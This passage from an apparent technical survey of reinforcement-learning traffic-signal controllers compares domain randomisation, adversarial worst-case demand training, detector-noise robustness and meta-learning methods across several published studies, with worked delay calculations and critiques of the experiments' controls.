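Huang and colleagues attribute the static agents' off-peak results to "severe overfitting", but those agents were only 1 to 5 percent slower than the fixed-time plan. Going from heavy to light traffic is also easier than the reverse, as the last section explained, and the experiment included no test on traffic heavier than the training traffic.

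The test also does not match the training method. Training varied the turning ratios, but the two test hours differ mainly in volume, which fell by more than 60 percent. Turning ratios probably differ between morning and late evening too, but Huang and colleagues report only the volumes. A test that kept the volume at 4,800 and changed the ratios would show whether the agents had learned to adjust the green split.

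The peak results are hard to explain by overfitting. If the static agents had specialised in the peak hour, they should have been hard to beat there, yet the randomised agents had travel times 2 to 9 percent lower in that hour. Randomised training may have led to better policies in general, perhaps because the agents explored more.

Peak waiting time rose from 215 to 231 seconds with randomisation for the agents that observed their neighbours, although their travel time fell. For MaxPressure, average waiting time is longer than average travel time, so the two averages must cover different vehicles, probably because some vehicles had not finished their trips when the hour ended. The randomised agents that saw only their own junction got about 130 fewer vehicles through the network than their static counterparts, so their lower travel time may partly reflect which vehicles were counted.

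The set of actions available to the agent made a larger difference than randomisation did. In this design the phases run in a fixed order, and the agent makes the next green a few seconds longer or shorter than in the previous cycle, or leaves it unchanged. An agent that always left it unchanged would run a fixed timetable. The off-peak travel time of 124 seconds in the table came from changes of 0, ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8 seconds. With 0, ±2, ±4, ±6 and ±8 seconds, travel time was 158 seconds, 22 percent worse than the fixed-time plan. With 0, ±5, ±10, ±15 and ±20 seconds, it was 145 seconds.

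Huang and colleagues explain that the one-second steps let the agent settle on a green time without oscillating, while the eight-second steps let it respond to sudden queues. But the first two sets have the same largest step and differ only in whether they include ±1 or ±6, so the 34-second gap between their results is surprisingly large. The policy may be very sensitive to fine steps, or results may vary a lot between training runs. Huang and colleagues do not report that variation. If it is large, the gains of 3 to 16 seconds from randomisation could partly be chance.

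Randomised ratios did not make up for weaknesses in other parts of the training. The agents with separate critics, described earlier, also trained on randomised ratios but were still slower off-peak than the fixed-time plan.

### Varying the volume as well

In the same 2023 paper, Müller and Sabatelli varied traffic volume together with many other settings. They trained PPO agents in SUMO on a junction in Lemgo, Germany, with cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians. For each one-hour episode, they drew new values for how closely drivers follow one another, how fast they accelerate, how long their vehicles are and how often the detectors fail, with up to 6 percent of vehicles missed. They multiplied the traffic volume by a factor between 0.85 and 1.18.

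Randomising driver behaviour also changes how heavily loaded the junction is. If cars cross the stop line every 2.2 seconds instead of every 2, the saturation flow falls from 1,800 to about 1,640 vehicles an hour, and the v/c rises by 10 percent with no extra traffic. This affects every phase roughly equally, so unlike a change in turning ratios, it hardly changes the best split.

Müller and Sabatelli tested the agents on a Vissim model of the same junction, with a more accurate layout and a different model of driver behaviour. The agent trained with randomisation had queues 26.6 percent shorter than a PPO agent trained without it. The longest vehicle wait in each lane, averaged over lanes and runs, was 33.7 percent shorter, at 137 seconds instead of 206. Pedestrian waits hardly differed.

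These gains are large, but the test used the nominal volume, the same volume the plain agent had trained on. They therefore measure robustness to different drivers, a different layout and noisy detectors, and give little evidence of how the agents handle changes in demand. The comparison also includes no conventional controller.

The study also tested model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for initial network weights from which a few training updates on a new task produce a good policy. Each set of randomised conditions served as one task. Compared with plain PPO, the resulting agent cut the longest vehicle waits by 52.3 percent and queues by 31.4 percent. Part of this improvement came from making pedestrians wait longer, as their average wait rose by 42 percent, from 3.5 to 4.9 seconds. The reward adds up penalties for vehicles and pedestrians, so an agent can improve its total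 by favouring vehicles.

MAML was also harder to train. It failed to learn from one-hour episodes and succeeded only with half-hour episodes that started at random times. Five further training episodes in the Vissim model brought no improvement on average, so MAML's advantage over plain randomisation existed before the agent adapted to anything. Müller and Sabatelli suggest that the further episodes didn't help because the rewards came from noisy detector readings.

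*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested domain randomisation more broadly, on ten networks built from five real locations. The agents trained in CityFlow and then ran in SUMO with the drivers, detectors, signal rules or objective altered. For altered drivers, the researchers based the random ranges partly on those of Müller and Sabatelli. Randomisation recovered about as much of the lost travel time as a method that estimated the new drivers' behaviour from test data. However, no method for altered drivers or detectors helped on every network, and on the least congested one even the best method did not improve on the untreated policy.

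Across all these changes, methods that estimated what had changed generally did better than methods that made the policy insensitive to it. Demand was the same in both simulators, so this finding applies to demand only by analogy. The analogy is close because a policy can either estimate the arrival rate from recent queues or make decisions that are tolerable at every arrival rate.

*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had earlier sampled demand far more widely. Its simulated junction has three incoming lanes on each of four roads and begins to saturate at about 3,000 vehicles an hour. Each 20-minute training episode starts at a total volume drawn from 0 to 6,000 vehicles an hour and ends at another at most 1,500 higher or lower. The division of traffic among the twelve lanes is also random at the start and at the end, and all the flows change steadily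 in between. The agent therefore trains on traffic that is rising, falling or shifting between approaches, which the test runs with steady demand described in the last section leave out.

The agent could still learn over this wide range, but the reward had to be chosen carefully. Each time a vehicle passes the light, the agent receives a reward equal to the vehicle's travel time raised to the power η. With η at 0.25, a vehicle that took 160 seconds adds only twice as much reward as one that took 10, so heavily delayed traffic doesn't dominate the total. Future rewards count for less, so the agent still gains by releasing vehicles early. The agent did better in light traffic with η at 0, which counts every vehicle equally, and better in dense traffic with η at 1, but 0.25 worked best over the whole range.

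Yan and colleagues also discounted rewards by elapsed seconds rather than by decision step. Choosing a new phase takes six seconds, including five of yellow and red, while keeping the current one takes one second. Standard discounting treats both as one step, which credits the agent with extra throughput whenever it switches. Without the correction, their agents struggled to learn in both light and heavy traffic.

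A single agent was tested on 150 one-hour episodes against MaxPressure and two cyclic controllers, whose settings were tuned separately for every episode. The agent did best at every volume. Its advantage was largest at medium volumes, where travel time was up to about 20 percent lower than under MaxPressure. The difference was small at around 1,000 or 5,000 vehicles an hour, because there is little to gain when roads are nearly empty or every lane has a queue.

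They then trained another agent for a real junction in Freiburg, Germany, which has fewer lanes. The training demand was again random, with the upper limit halved to 3,000 vehicles an hour. The test replayed the traffic detectors recorded there throughout 4 February 2020, when volume ranged from almost zero to 1,740 vehicles an hour. Average travel time was nearly 30 percent lower with the agent than with the conventional controllers, even though the controllers were tuned on that day's traffic and the agent had never trained on it.

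The Freiburg result is good evidence that one policy trained on random demand can handle quiet and busy hours. The recorded volumes lie well inside the training range, so they don't test the policy on heavier traffic than it trained on. Some of the agent's advantage may come from receiving the position and speed of every vehicle within 150 metres, which is far more than most real detectors provide. Yan and colleagues did not train a comparison agent on fixed demand, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from randomising demand.

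A full day of recorded traffic can also provide variety without random sampling, as in Alsaqabi's training, which used counts from Kuwait. Recorded days are realistic, but they contain only the combinations of volume and turning traffic that happened to occur.

None of these studies uses the same tests to compare agents trained with random volumes, with random turning ratios and with both. Such a comparison would show whether randomising turning ratios alone protects a policy against changes in volume, as the Taoyuan results suggest, and whether the unstable rewards that Huang and colleagues fear do much harm.

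### Reusing recorded traffic

Every new demand requires new simulation, which takes up most of the training time. Data augmentation adds variety with less computation by altering existing simulated observations before the network learns from them. *ADLight* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a junction as a table with one row for each movement, giving its flow, occupancy, number of lanes and whether it has green. Its movement shuffle method rearranges the rows. Rotating a junction on the map shouldn't change how long the current green ought to last, so a recording of heavy north–south traffic can also be used as an example of heavy east–west traffic.

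One agent trained on eight simulated junctions was tested on three others and compared with agents trained specifically for each of those three. Vehicles waited 63 percent longer on average than under the specialised agents when the agent was trained without the shuffle, and 24 percent longer when it was trained with it. After a further million training steps on each new junction, the gap fell to 5 percent, while training from scratch took about six million steps.

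The experiment changed the lanes, phases and roads, so it does not measure robustness to demand. It is still a useful warning that more varied training made transfer worse until the method also taught the agent which differences to ignore. Agents trained on a single junction lost 34 to 41 percent when moved to the three new ones, less than the agent trained on eight junctions without the shuffle.

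*UniTSA* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) alters the number of lanes and the traffic flow, adds random noise, and masks some inputs. The agent observes several recent snapshots of the junction at once, and the method alters them all in the same way to keep the sequence consistent.

Scaling the flow comes closest to randomising volume, but it rests on a less sound assumption than rotation, because doubling a junction's traffic often changes the best decision and rotating the junction doesn't. If the method doubles the counts in an off-peak recording, the vehicles that arrive next still come at the off-peak rate, so the agent would learn that a fairly long queue is followed by light traffic. Running new simulations avoids this error because the traffic that follows a queue matches the volume that produced it.

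### How wide to randomise

If demand varies only slightly during training, a timetable remains almost as good as a policy that responds to traffic. Suppose the example junction keeps a total of 1,200 vehicles an hour, but the simulator randomly moves some of them from one phase to the other. By Webster's formulas, moving 30 vehicles makes delay under the 25-second timetable about 3 percent higher than with the right split. The gap grows to 13 percent with 60 vehicles and about 50 percent with 100. At 150, the busier phase reaches its capacity and the queue never settles. An agent therefore gains little by abandoning a timetable when demand varies by 5 percent, but gains a lot when it varies by 15 or 20 percent.

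The range also has to match the changes the controller will face. The factor of 0.85 to 1.18 used for Lemgo would cover errors in traffic counts and much of the variation within a peak hour, but not a whole day in Taoyuan, where the off-peak hour has less than 40 percent of the peak volume.

Upward changes in demand matter more than downward ones. *SelectLight* (2026) tests a controller that learns to choose among signal plans that an optimiser generates as traffic changes. The researchers trained it at 1, 1.5 or 2 times the base traffic volume in the Chinese city of Lianyungang, then ran it at the other two levels. In five of the six combinations, it performed 0.18 to 3.48 percent worse than if it had trained at the new level. The loss was larger when it trained at the base volume and ran at twice that volume. A training range should therefore extend somewhat above the highest volume a city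 expects, even if that makes the range lopsided.

Training on too wide a range of demand can also harm performance. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses domain randomisation to control a laser, describes setting the limits of the range by hand as "an inherently brittle process". Limits that are too narrow hinder generalisation, while limits that are too wide make the policy so cautious that it does worse in the conditions it meets. The paper compares hand-set limits with a method that widens the range automatically.

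*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025), on mobile-phone networks, warns about impossible scenarios and rewards that vary so much that training fails to settle. It recommends limits set by experts and a curriculum, in which training starts with easier conditions and gradually adds harder ones. A traffic agent could start near the average hour and move on to quieter and busier ones. The lane shares that Yan and colleagues draw are of doubtful realism, since they often give a left-turn lane as much traffic as a through lane. Their agent still did well in Freiburg, so unrealistic episodes are not always harmful.

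Wider demand ranges also take longer to learn. The three-pattern agent that Kwesiga and colleagues trained was more robust but took longer to train. In *CROSS* (2026), a single policy learns several synthetic traffic scenarios at once, and the researchers trained every method for about 3,000 episodes to reach convergence.

The evidence on peak performance is mixed. In Taoyuan, agents trained on randomised demand had lower peak travel times than those trained on static demand, and the policy trained on three patterns did almost as well on familiar traffic as the specialist. In the *ADLight* experiments, where the agent had to cover different junctions as well as different traffic, waits under the general policy were 10 to 25 percent longer than under specialised agents at seven of the eight training junctions, and about three times as long at the eighth, which had only two phases.

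Even with a well-chosen range of demands, training optimises average performance, so the best policy may perform badly on demands that rarely occur in training. For example, a policy improves the average if it saves each driver one second in 19 episodes out of 20 and delays each driver by 15 seconds in the other, even if that episode represents the traffic after every football match.

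## Training against the hardest demand

If every episode has the same number of drivers, the policy in the football example gains 0.2 seconds per driver on average, while the traffic after the match gets 15 seconds worse. Two scores separate these effects. For a policy with parameters θ and a set of K demand patterns, let Jₖ(θ) be the expected return under pattern k. Then

J_avg(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ Jₖ(θ)

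J_worst(θ) = minₖ Jₖ(θ)

The returns are negative measures of congestion, so the minimum return comes from the demand pattern that the policy handles worst. Distributionally robust training raises this worst-case return, or something close to it, whereas ordinary training on many patterns raises the average.

### What an average can hide

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in image recognition in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds usually appeared in front of water. The network classified 97.3 percent of test photographs correctly, but only 60.0 percent in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

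Traffic engineers had already tried designing signal timings for difficult demand. In *Robust optimal traffic signal timing*, Yin (2008) computed fixed timings that are less sensitive to fluctuating flows or perform better in the worst case, without giving up much ordinary performance. Zhang, Yin and Lou, in *Robust signal timing for arterials under day-to-day demand variations*, took a middle course by minimising expected delay over only the demand scenarios with serious consequences.

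The worst-case score can hide failures too. Running the example junction's peak plan all day adds about 3 seconds to each off-peak driver's delay, but the peak is still the worst case, so the score does not change. Training only on the worst case would therefore not teach an agent to shorten its greens in quiet traffic. A useful method has to track both scores.

### An adversary that chooses the traffic

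In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first train ordinary signal controllers. They then freeze these controllers and train a second learner, called a worst-case estimator, to find traffic that the controllers handle badly. Finally, they retrain the controllers on that traffic.

The estimator acts once every 600 seconds. It receives the average speed and density of traffic at each junction over the previous ten minutes, which makes 18 numbers for a network of nine junctions. It then gives each demand pattern in the set a weight wₖ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and they determine the traffic for the next ten minutes:

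λ_mix = Σₖ wₖ λ⁽ᵏ⁾

Here λ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of flows in pattern k. The simulator generates this mixture while the controllers choose phases as usual. At the end of the window, the estimator's reward r is the total time vehicles spent waiting.

Training the estimator means raising the average of

r · log μ(w | s)

where μ(w | s) is the probability that it chooses the weights w after observing s. Each update makes the mixtures it tried more probable, and has the strongest effect on those that caused the most waiting. During retraining, the controllers earn their own reward for keeping traffic moving, so the two learners have opposing goals.

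The estimator is a contextual bandit, a learner rewarded only for the immediate result of each choice. It is therefore not trained to build up a jam over several windows, although some of the waiting it is rewarded for comes from queues left by the previous window. The formula also doesn't subtract an estimate of expected waiting, which PPO's critic would provide, so learning is noisier.

### What a mixture does to traffic

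Suppose the example junction has four approaches, each with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, and the set contains two patterns. In the inbound pattern, 900 vehicles an hour arrive from the north and 300 from the south. In the outbound pattern, these are swapped. Both patterns have 600 vehicles an hour from each of the east and west. If the estimator gives the inbound pattern a weight of 0.7 and the outbound pattern 0.3, the weighted average demand is 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 300 = 720 vehicles an hour from the north and 480 from the south, with east and west still at 600. With equal weights, every approach has 600.

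This equal mixture is much easier to serve than either pattern. It is the junction's original peak demand, with a delay of 25 seconds. In each pattern, the north–south phase has to serve an approach with 900 vehicles an hour, so the flow ratios sum to 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. This gives a Webster cycle of 120 seconds and an average delay of about 50 seconds.

The green time a phase needs depends on its busiest approach, and averaging demand patterns flattens peaks that fall on different approaches. As long as drivers keep to the same routes, the flow ratios of a mixture therefore never sum to more than those of the most demanding pattern in it. Mixing can still make traffic slightly harder in other ways. For example, under the right timing, 900 vehicles an hour on one phase and 300 on the other cause slightly less delay than 600 on each, which is the even mixture of that pattern and its reverse.

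The earlier theory of worst-case training uses a different kind of mixture. Sagawa and colleagues mix groups of photographs, but each photograph still comes from one group. The mixture's expected error is the weighted average of the groups' errors, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The traffic equivalent would be to run the inbound pattern in 70 percent of windows and the outbound pattern in the other 30 percent. With the right timing for each pattern, delay would stay at about 50 seconds, apart from the effects of switching between them.

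The traffic estimator can come close to this by putting nearly all the weight on one pattern, and training rewards it for doing so when that pattern causes the most waiting. But it first has to try such weights. If its early choices were spread evenly over all possible combinations of eight weights, one pattern would have more than three-quarters of the total in only about one window in 2,000, or about three of the 6,400 windows Pei and colleagues trained it on. A neural network's early choices may be spread quite differently. A plot of the chosen weights would settle this, but their paper does not include one.

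### The Athens grid

The experiments used a three-by-three grid with block lengths from central Athens. Each road had four lanes in each direction, unlike the real streets. All nine junctions shared one PPO policy, which chose among eight signal phases. The baseline agents trained only on even demand, with 400 vehicles an hour on each of the 12 roads into the grid (4,800 in total) and destinations drawn at random.

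The robust agents started from this baseline and retrained on mixtures of eight demand patterns. One came from vehicle trajectories recorded in Athens. The other seven were synthetic and included corridor, diagonal, inbound and outbound traffic. Every pattern totaled 5,000 vehicles an hour.

The average queue over the eight patterns fell from 74 to 40 vehicles after retraining. On the worst pattern it fell by 51 percent, from 105 to 51 vehicles, and the lowest average speed rose from 4.7 to 6.5 metres per second. These worst-case figures compare different patterns before and after retraining. The baseline had its longest queues on the recorded Athens pattern, where retraining shortened them by 69 percent, and the robust agents had theirs on a synthetic pattern, where the reduction was 21 percent.

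The researchers also tested a pattern from a simulation of the US city of Sioux Falls that neither set of agents had trained on. Queues there fell by 42 percent, about as much as on the training patterns.

These gains are large, but the robust agents differed from the baseline agents in more than the demand they trained on. Baseline episodes lasted 900 seconds, retraining episodes 9,600 seconds, and test runs 3,600 seconds. A slowly growing queue never becomes long in a 15-minute episode, so the baseline agents had little practice with queues that take most of an hour to form. Retraining also increased the controllers' simulated training time by 28 percent.

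The results suggest that the baseline had weaknesses besides overfitting to demand. One synthetic pattern is nearly uniform, like the baseline's training demand but with 4 percent more traffic. The baseline should have done well on it, yet retraining shortened queues by at least 21 percent on every pattern. Longer episodes or additional training may explain part of the improvement.

### Eleven patterns, two networks and four algorithms

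The same group extended the method in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*. The networks were a five-by-five grid and a part of Monaco with 30 signalised junctions of varying layout. The eleven traffic patterns again had roughly constant total volume, about 3,000 vehicles an hour on the grid and 2,383 in Monaco.

The experiments covered four algorithms. IA2C and PPO train a policy together with a critic. MA2C does the same but also gives each agent its neighbours' recent action probabilities. IQL-LR estimates the value of each action with linear regression instead of a neural network. The table gives the average number of queued vehicles before and after robust retraining. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage reductions in the paper.

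| Network and algorithm | Average over patterns, before | Average over patterns, after | Worst pattern, before | Worst pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, IA2C | 115.0 | 109.0 | about 220 | 179.7 |
| Grid, MA2C | 112.9 | 94.9 | 203.0 | 148.9 |
| Grid, IQL-LR | 159.6 | 104.2 | about 351 | 279.7 |
| Grid, PPO | 94.5 | 16.7 | 250.0 | 33.7 |
| Monaco, IA2C | 55.3 | 15.7 | 203.2 | 55.5 |
| Monaco, MA2C | 19.4 | 13.7 | about 49 | 47.2 |
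| Monaco, IQL-LR | 124.1 | 26.3 | 315.5 | 80.7 |
| Monaco, PPO | 64.4 | 15.8 | 215.1 | 55.1 |

Some of the percentages in the paper do not match its means. For PPO on the grid, the stated reduction is 83.46 percent, but the reduction calculated from the means is 82.3 percent. For IA2C on the grid, the stated figure is 4.32 percent and the calculated one is 5.2 percent. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion, and the Monaco percentages do match.

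The baseline PPO agent's average queue on the grid was 94.5 vehicles overall, but 250 with heavy traffic from west to east. Training against the hardest demand improved both the average and worst-case scores in all eight cases, so the agents did not give up average performance for protection in the worst case. On the grid alone, the improvement in average queue ranged from 5 to 82 percent.

In these experiments, the estimator continues to learn because the hardest pattern can change as the controllers improve. For PPO on the grid, the hardest pattern changed from west-to-east to another one. In Athens, the estimator stayed frozen during retraining, so it kept choosing traffic that had been hard for the original baseline. No experiment compares a frozen estimator with a continuously updated one on the same network, so the benefit of updating is unknown.

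Training a policy and its adversary at once can also be unstable. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) explain that when the two learn on equal terms, a small change in the adversary's strategy can cause a large change in the policy. They reduce this instability by accounting for the adversary's likely response when updating the policy.

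### Extra training or harder training

The baselines in the larger experiments had already trained on all eleven patterns. Each 6,600-second episode ran through the patterns once, always in the same order, for ten minutes each. Training lasted a million steps, or about 760 episodes if a step is one five-second decision. The robust agents started from these baselines and trained for another 1,000 episodes, which would give them about 2.3 times as much training in total.

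No control group received the same additional training without the adversary, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing hard traffic, from the additional training itself, or from no longer presenting the patterns in a fixed order. The paper lists extended baseline training as future work.

The Monaco results give some reason to suspect that practice mattered. The MA2C baseline, trained on the fixed schedule, had an average queue of 19.4 vehicles. That was shorter than IQL-LR's queue after robust retraining and close to the 15.7 and 15.8 that IA2C and PPO reached. Cycling through the patterns can therefore produce a good policy, and the other three baselines may not have finished learning.

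Robust retraining lowered MA2C's average queue by 29 percent but its worst queue by only 3.5 percent, although the method aims to improve the worst case. After retraining, IA2C, MA2C and PPO all had their longest queues, 47 to 55 vehicles, on the same pattern. That pattern may be harder for any controller in this network. A worst-case score does not distinguish difficult traffic from poor control, but comparing each controller's queue on a pattern with that of a controller trained specifically for that pattern would.

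The missing controls are in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025), a study of package sorting in Amazon warehouses. The traffic method takes its estimator from this paper. In the warehouse, learned agents assign chutes to destinations, and a package goes round again if no chute is free for it. The mix of destinations varies with the season. The paper's estimator picks one recorded arrival pattern at a time instead of averaging several.

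In a small simulation with nine arrival patterns, 2.16 percent of packets recirculated under a policy from ordinary training on those patterns. The figure was 1.56 percent when training used patterns chosen at random at every step, and 0.56 percent when it used the learned worst case. Searching all the patterns for the worst one at each step gave 0.55 percent but took about ten times as long. Specialist policies, each trained for a single pattern, reached 0.53 percent. In this setting, training on hard cases worked clearly better than variety alone and almost as well as training specialists.

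In traffic simulations, training on selected difficult cases can work better or worse than training on random variation. In *cMALC-D*, Satheesh, Powell and Wei (2025) trained signal controllers while varying vehicle properties, including length, speed, acceleration and spacing. They compared random variation with prioritised level replay, which returns to settings where the agents' value estimates were most wrong. In a 16-junction Hangzhou network, average delay was 176 seconds with replay and 242 with random variation. In a 12-junction Jinan network, it was 786 seconds with replay and 757 with random variation. Agents trained on a single setting did better than both in Jinan, with an average delay of 550 seconds.

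These experiments varied the vehicles, not the demand, and the replay method selects the cases a controller can learn most from, which are not necessarily the most congested. The results still show that the benefit of training on hard cases depends on the network. A direct test for demand would train each baseline for another 1,000 episodes in three ways: with one pattern drawn at random for each window, with random mixtures, and with the adversary's mixtures.

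The robust agents are clearly better than the agents they started from, but neither traffic experiment includes a conventional controller, so the results do not show whether the robust agents beat actuated control or MaxPressure. The ten test runs behind each figure also use the same trained policy, so they show how results vary with random arrivals but not how they vary between training runs.

### Errors in the detectors

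Researchers also use "robust" for controllers that cope with faulty measurements, which is a different problem. Bukharin and colleagues train agents against an adversary that alters their observations, and they test the method on traffic lights. Their aim is a smooth policy, one whose decisions change little when the observation changes little:

‖π(· | s) − π(· | s′)‖₁ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

The left side adds up the changes in the probabilities of all actions, and L limits how fast they can change. Bukharin and colleagues prove that if measurement errors are no larger than ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected return falls by at most 2Lε / (1 − γ)². A smaller L therefore lowers the limit on the harm a faulty detector can do.

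A memorised timetable satisfies this condition perfectly. It doesn't use the lane counts, so L is zero and errors in them have no effect, yet it fails as soon as demand changes. If a detector reports eight cars instead of ten, the traffic itself hasn't changed, and the best decision is usually the same. When demand changes, the best decision changes too, and the detectors are reporting the traffic correctly. Training a policy to react less therefore helps with detector errors but can make it worse at handling changes in demand. Bukharin and colleagues report that their method also helps with changed dynamics, but their argument for this relies on the change being small.

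Al Rafi and colleagues separate the two problems by holding demand constant while they add noise, disable detectors or shorten the stretch of road that detectors cover. Shorter coverage caused the largest typical loss and failed detectors the smallest. Reconstructing the true readings was the most effective remedy for bad ones. *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses a generative model to deal with missing data and deliberate attacks.

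The two problems can interact at a real junction. A broken detector that reports an empty lane looks like a fall in demand, and a controller trained to respond strongly to demand would shorten the green for a queue that is still there. Training against hard demand doesn't prepare the controller for this, because the estimator changes only the traffic, not the detector readings.

### The limits of the chosen patterns

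The adversary can only mix patterns that the researchers supplied. Every pattern in the Athens set has 5,000 vehicles an hour, so every mixture does too. Neither the training nor the tests included a quiet night or a peak with 20 percent more traffic. A mixture also cannot put more traffic on a road into the network than that road's highest flow in any single pattern. If a bridge closure sent twice that flow down one street, no choice of weights could reproduce it.

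The unseen patterns tested so far are close to the training set in total demand. The researchers scaled the Sioux Falls pattern to the same 5,000 vehicles an hour. In Monaco, the twelfth pattern is the original demand from the city's traffic model, and the eleven training patterns redistribute the same total. All four algorithms performed better on the twelfth pattern after retraining, which the researchers describe as a possible sign of generalisation that needs further study.

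Even within the set of demands used for training, good worst-case results do not guarantee good ones on new data. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise hair colour correctly classified 41.1 percent of the test photographs in its worst group, whether it was trained to minimise average loss or worst-group loss. It had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so there was almost no error left for worst-case training to reduce. Worst-case training raised the figure, to 86.7 percent, only when they limited how closely the network could fit the training data.

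Adding more extreme patterns protects the controllers against a wider range of demand but can distort training. Sagawa and colleagues warn that too broad a set trains a model for implausible cases. The risk is greater at a traffic signal because the estimator's reward increases with waiting. If the set includes a demand that no signal plan could serve, the estimator will tend to choose it, and the controllers will spend much of their training in jams where their decisions hardly matter. Rewarding the estimator only for waiting beyond what a specialist controller would cause on the same pattern would remove that incentive, but it requires training a specialist for every pattern first.

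## Grouping traffic patterns and adapting to new ones

Random and adversarial training both produce a policy whose weights stay fixed once training ends. Another approach has the controller identify the type of traffic and change its behaviour to match. Some controllers train a little further on the new traffic, and others choose among stored policies. Both kinds take time to detect a change, and those that train further also delay drivers at their junction while they learn.

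### Weights that need only a few updates

A policy that does well on average can be a poor starting point for further training. MAML, the meta-learning method that Müller and Sabatelli tested, chooses its starting weights with that further training in mind, using an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop copies the shared starting weights θ₀, runs traffic scenario i, collects data Dᵢ and updates the copy:

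θᵢ = θ₀ − α ∇L(θ₀; Dᵢ)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's estimates are, and α is the size of the step. The updated copy then controls the same scenario and collects fresh data Dᵢ′. The outer loop uses these data from all the scenarios to improve the starting weights:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ; Dᵢ′)

Here β is the outer loop's step size. Because this loss is computed with the updated weights θᵢ, the outer loop favours starting weights that perform well after the update, even if they perform badly before it.

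Suppose a controller has a single weight θ, its green time in seconds. Its loss is 4(θ − 25)² at peak and (θ − 10)² off-peak, so errors at peak add more to the loss, and α is 0.1. Ordinary training on both periods settles on 22 seconds. One update from there gives 24.4 seconds at peak but 19.6 off-peak, still far from the ideal 10. MAML would start at 13 seconds, which one update turns into 22.6 at peak and 12.4 off-peak. The total loss after the update is 29 with MAML and 94 with ordinary training, but before the update it is 585 with MAML and 180 with ordinary training. A meta-learned controller can therefore perform worse than an ordinary one until it has had some training on the new traffic.

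*MetaLight* (Zang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to traffic signals, mainly to help a controller learn quickly at junctions with a different layout. Its controller uses FRAP++, a DQN-style network that can handle different numbers of lanes and phases. The controller updates its weights after every ten-second decision, and the shared starting weights change after every ten of those updates. The MAML baseline updates its controller only at the end of each one-hour episode.

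After training on Hangzhou junctions, MetaLight cut travel time on the approach lanes by an average of 22.6 percent compared with the best alternative when the set of phases was new. When only the traffic was new, the average gain was 5.5 percent, and MetaLight was slightly worse in one of the six scenarios. The strongest alternatives included an ordinary policy that had trained at a similar junction and then continued to learn. When the traffic came from other cities, the gain was 21 percent, even with familiar phases. Meta-learning therefore helped least when the new traffic came from the same city, as it would when a city's own demand changes.

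Taschin and colleagues later tested MetaLight on changes in demand alone. They trained it on 25 variations of five traffic patterns at one junction, then compared it with policies trained from scratch for each of five new scenarios. In the two scenarios with 30 percent more total traffic, MetaLight's travel times were only 4 to 5 percent longer, while an ordinary policy that did not adapt was 66 percent slower in one of them. MetaLight did worse in two of the three scenarios that changed how traffic divided among the movements. Its travel times there were 96 and 97 seconds, which were 12 and 22 percent longer than those of the policies trained for each scenario. The ordinary policy took 83 and 85 seconds without adapting.

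They also used recorded counts from a junction in Orem, Utah. In the morning and midday scenarios, MetaLight was the fastest or within a second of the fastest. The evening peak had almost 60 percent more traffic. There, an ordinary policy that adapted was 9 seconds faster than MetaLight after training on morning data, and one that did not adapt was 5 seconds faster after training on midday data.

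Taschin and colleagues' explanation is that value-based learning passes information back only one decision at a time. If a short green causes a long queue five decisions later, the information has to travel back through five estimates, so one or two updates may not be enough. In their experiments, performance improved up to about three update steps and then got worse. MetaLight learns starting weights that are meant to be adapted in a few updates, but a large change in demand may need many.

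Adaptation took about two minutes of computing, against two hours for training from scratch, which is useful when a city has many junctions to set up. The two minutes do not include collecting the data, which on a real street happens in real time. In *ModelLight*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the number of interactions the controller needs with real traffic by training it partly on learned models of the junction.

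### One starting point for each kind of traffic

In the green-time example, a single starting point had to serve both periods. With a separate starting point for each period, the controller could start at 25 seconds in the peak and 10 off-peak and would need no updates. *GeneraLight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to demand by sorting traffic patterns into groups and learning a set of starting weights for each group.

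GeneraLight runs a controller on each training flow and records the observations, actions, rewards and average travel time. Every few training rounds, it uses k-means clustering to group flows with similar records. It then trains starting weights for each cluster with the inner and outer loops of MAML. Three clusters worked best. With more than five, each cluster had too few flows to learn from.

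In new traffic, the controller begins with a warm-up in which it chooses phases at random. A small neural network uses the observations, actions and rewards from this period to predict the cluster, because average travel time is available only after the run. The controller then loads that cluster's weights and keeps training for the rest of the run. The prediction was right more than 75 percent of the time. Some of the errors may occur because the network learned from data produced by trained controllers, whereas the warm-up data come from random actions.

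Liu and colleagues had only eleven one-hour recordings from their Hangzhou junction, too few to test how performance falls as traffic changes. They added some rearranged and synthetic flows and used them all to train a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates traffic flows and another learns to tell them from the originals. Each flow is a table that counts the vehicles on each route in each time interval. To measure how far a set of generated flows D is from the original set D₀, they used the Wasserstein distance:

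W(D, D₀) = min over pairings of E‖x − y‖

The Wasserstein distance W between two sets of traffic flows is found by pairing each flow in one set with a flow in the other so that the average difference within pairs is as small as possible. A generator is normally trained to minimise W, but Liu and colleagues trained theirs to bring W close to a chosen distance ε by minimising (W − ε)². They also penalised large changes in the total number of vehicles and abrupt jumps between neighbouring intervals. The test flows therefore differ from the originals mostly in which routes vehicles take and when they arrive.

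The table shows mean travel time in seconds at the Hangzhou junction. PressLight is a DQN agent with pressure as its reward, and FRAP is the network that MetaLight's FRAP++ extends.

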